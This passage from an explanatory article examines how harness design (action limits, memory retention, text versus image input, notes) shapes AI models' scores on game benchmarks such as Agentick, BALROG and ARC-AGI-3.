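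Fu and colleagues tested two models on four games with limits of one, five and ten actions per query. In seven of the eight pairings of model and game, the shorter limits made no significant difference. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash in Breakout, which scored 4.6 when it chose one action at a time and 3.7 when it could choose up to ten. Ten actions commit the model to a full second of paddle movements, which is risky when the ball is close.

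### Separate scores for separate abilities

Atari games test several abilities at once, so Fu and colleagues needed extra questions and a judge to separate them. Agentick instead groups its 37 small grid-world tasks by ability and reports separate scores for navigation, planning, reasoning, memory, generalisation and working with other agents. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a program written to solve the task.

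Berseth found that the best agent depended on the group of tasks. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, had the highest overall score, 0.447, after training on 250,000 examples of the solver programs' moves. It came first in navigation, planning, reasoning and memory. GPT-5 mini, which had no training on the tasks, led in generalisation with 0.437. PPO, trained from pixels separately on each task and difficulty level, led in the multi-agent tasks with 0.432. Berseth did not test any company's largest models, so these scores do not show how well the best general-purpose models would do.

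Both of Agentick's built-in harnesses give a language model only the current observation, so the fine-tuned Qwen could not remember anything within an episode. It still had the highest score on the memory tasks, 0.413 on a scale from random play (0) to the solver programs (1). Evidently an agent can score that high without memory. One of the four tasks in the group, Delayed Gratification, requires the agent to pass up nearby decoys and reach a distant goal, which sounds more like a test of restraint. As with the mazes in POPGym, the group label doesn't establish what the score measures.

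Agentick makes it easy to vary the harness while keeping the task fixed. One built-in harness asks for an action immediately, and the other asks the model to reason briefly first. With a text grid as input, the original Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 with the first and 0.228 with the second. Reasoning first raised scores threefold to tenfold across the Qwen models tested. After fine-tuning on the solvers' moves, the model scored almost the same with both harnesses, 0.447 and 0.444. Fine-tuning had apparently taught it to do directly what it had previously needed written reasoning to do.

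The same harness and model scored higher when the observation was a grid of characters (0.228) than when it was a description in sentences (0.181). A grid keeps neighbouring squares next to each other, whereas the model has to reconstruct the layout from a description. Both formats identify the objects for the model, so neither score depends on recognising them in a picture.

GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 all had a success rate of zero on several hard reasoning tasks, including Lights Out and graph colouring. Berseth suggests that prompting alone cannot produce the systematic search these tasks require, but the evidence is limited because all three were economy models and could not see their earlier moves. Results from stronger models on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, show that access to its history can greatly affect a model's performance.

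### Familiar games

BALROG uses six existing environments, including NetHack, MiniHack, the survival game Crafter and BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. The harness can describe each scene in text. In BabyAI, for example, the description may place a key one step to the right and two steps ahead, according to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page. The model then doesn't have to find the key in an image or work out its distance, but it still has to choose what to do and, in the harder games, plan over many steps and keep track of what has happened.

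In *BALROG* (Paglieri, 2024), models made worse decisions when given images and text than when given text alone. The games were the same, so the drop came from how the models handled visual input rather than from a greater need for planning. Models' vision has improved since 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

BALROG scores most of the simpler tasks as pass or fail and gives partial credit in the longer games. In NetHack, progress depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the model reaches. Partial credit is useful because almost no run comes close to finishing the game, but a model might gain some by hurrying downstairs with little regard for survival.

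Removing a model's prior knowledge from a test is harder than removing images. People have written about NetHack since 1987, so a model may know which foods are poisonous before it starts playing, while a trained agent would have to learn this by dying in the game. Another BALROG environment is based on Baba Is You, a 2019 puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Quesma (2026) found that several models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, passed all eight opening levels of the original game. Solutions to those levels have been online for years, so it is hard to tell how much the models reasoned and how much they recalled.

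Pokémon games demand more of a player, who must find the way between towns, caves and buildings that extend far beyond one screen and return to places seen hours earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed on a public stream with a harness that let it see only the game's picture. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 also finished the game, with what Strands Agents quotes as a "minimal, vision-only harness".

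A model that sees only screenshots has to recognise where it is and choose each step, so the game tests its ability to navigate. A harness could remove most of that work by reading the player's coordinates from the console's memory, drawing a map of every square visited and offering a command for walking to any point on it. The model would then only have to name a destination, and ordinary pathfinding software would choose the steps. Similarly, with a list of unfinished tasks, the model would not have to remember that it had passed a locked door.

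A "vision-only" model can still use saved notes or summaries of earlier discoveries, and this one almost certainly did, because a complete playthrough is too long to fit in a model's input. FireRed is also a 2004 remake of a 1996 game with many published walkthroughs, so a model could have learned the order of the towns, and which obstacle blocks which road, before playing. A run like this is good evidence that the model can combine such knowledge with what is on screen for a very long time, but weak evidence that it could find its way through an unknown world.

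A model can rely less on prior knowledge when a game is new. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so much of what people have written about the first game may also apply to it.

Supplying a map and notes doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well. The research group Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers, a card game about exploring a wilderness, up to 30 times in a row. The models received the rulebook, a card database, the map of locations, and encouragement to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed very little sign of improving and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. They lacked the ability to learn from experience, even though the harness gave them storage.

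### ARC-AGI-3 and the discovery of goals

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of purpose-made, turn-based puzzle games, designed to remove the help models get from prior knowledge and instructions. At each step, the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of colours as text, together with the permitted actions. The harness provides no rules, list of objects or statement of the goal. To progress, the model has to try actions, work out how the game responds, infer what counts as winning and then plan how to win.

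A model playing ARC-AGI-3 doesn't change its weights, unlike an agent that explores Montezuma's Revenge throughout its training. The model has to discover the rules and use them in the same run, so it must remember its experiments.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. About 500 members of the public played the games, and a score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the median among people who completed that level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, so human-level play is well below 100%.

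Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. The models seemed barely able to explore.

OpenAI then examined the official harness and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and some brief notes. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A single grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most 42 past screens, a longer version of DQN's four-screen stack. The model lost anything it had learned from earlier screens unless a surviving note recorded it.

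OpenAI changed the harness so that it kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and summarised old history instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither change gave the model any information about the games, so much of what had looked like poor exploration was an inability to retain what it learned by exploring.

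ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, replied that a standard harness without any company's special settings allows fair comparisons, according to The Decoder. A common harness gives every model the same setup, but it can disadvantage a model that relies on seeing its earlier reasoning. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for both kinds of harness. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write, while the provider adapter preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories.

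| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness restricted Astra by making it lose its reasoning and history, which lowered its score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by 80 at low effort. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to the score. Even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve, the adapter raised the score by 61 points, which suggests that better access to the history accounted for much of the benefit.

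The standard score also tests how well a model decides what to write down. Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. This is close to a written version of the game state, and a later copy of the model could act on it without seeing the earlier moves.

The adapter's results are also strong evidence that Astra explores efficiently. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average, which it could not have done if it had found the rules by trying everything.

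In two other harnesses, the model still has to discover the rules, but a conventional search program can do much of the planning and navigation. In PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote a maze solver, then added code for combat and for predicting the patrols. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this reached 99% on the public games, partly because they reran the low-scoring games with Fable 5 and kept the better result.

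ARC Prize's *Results* table, as of 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. GPT-6.2 Astra got its score with a provider adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The table lists one score per model without the harness used, which makes progress over time hard to judge. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, which is the standard-harness score, and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, which is consistent with use of the adapter. That is a rise of 92 points, but with the standard harness for both models the rise was 55 points, which is still very large.

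The best models can now explore an unfamiliar game, work out its goal and reach it efficiently, if the harness preserves what they learn. The games are still small and deterministic, with a fixed goal to discover. They are also turn-based and presented as text, so they do not test interpreting moving images or reacting in time, the two most prominent difficulties in Atari.

### Controlling a body

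A simulated robot would bring some of those difficulties back. Suppose a general-purpose model controls a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, tries each one ten times and succeeds in half of the 100 attempts. Which abilities this result measures depends heavily on the commands the harness accepts. If the model can order the robot to walk to a table, other software handles balance and footwork, and the model mainly has to understand the scene and plan. If the model sets the joints itself, timing and fine control matter as well. The total also doesn't show whether the model succeeds about half the time on every task, or reliably on five tasks and never on the other five.
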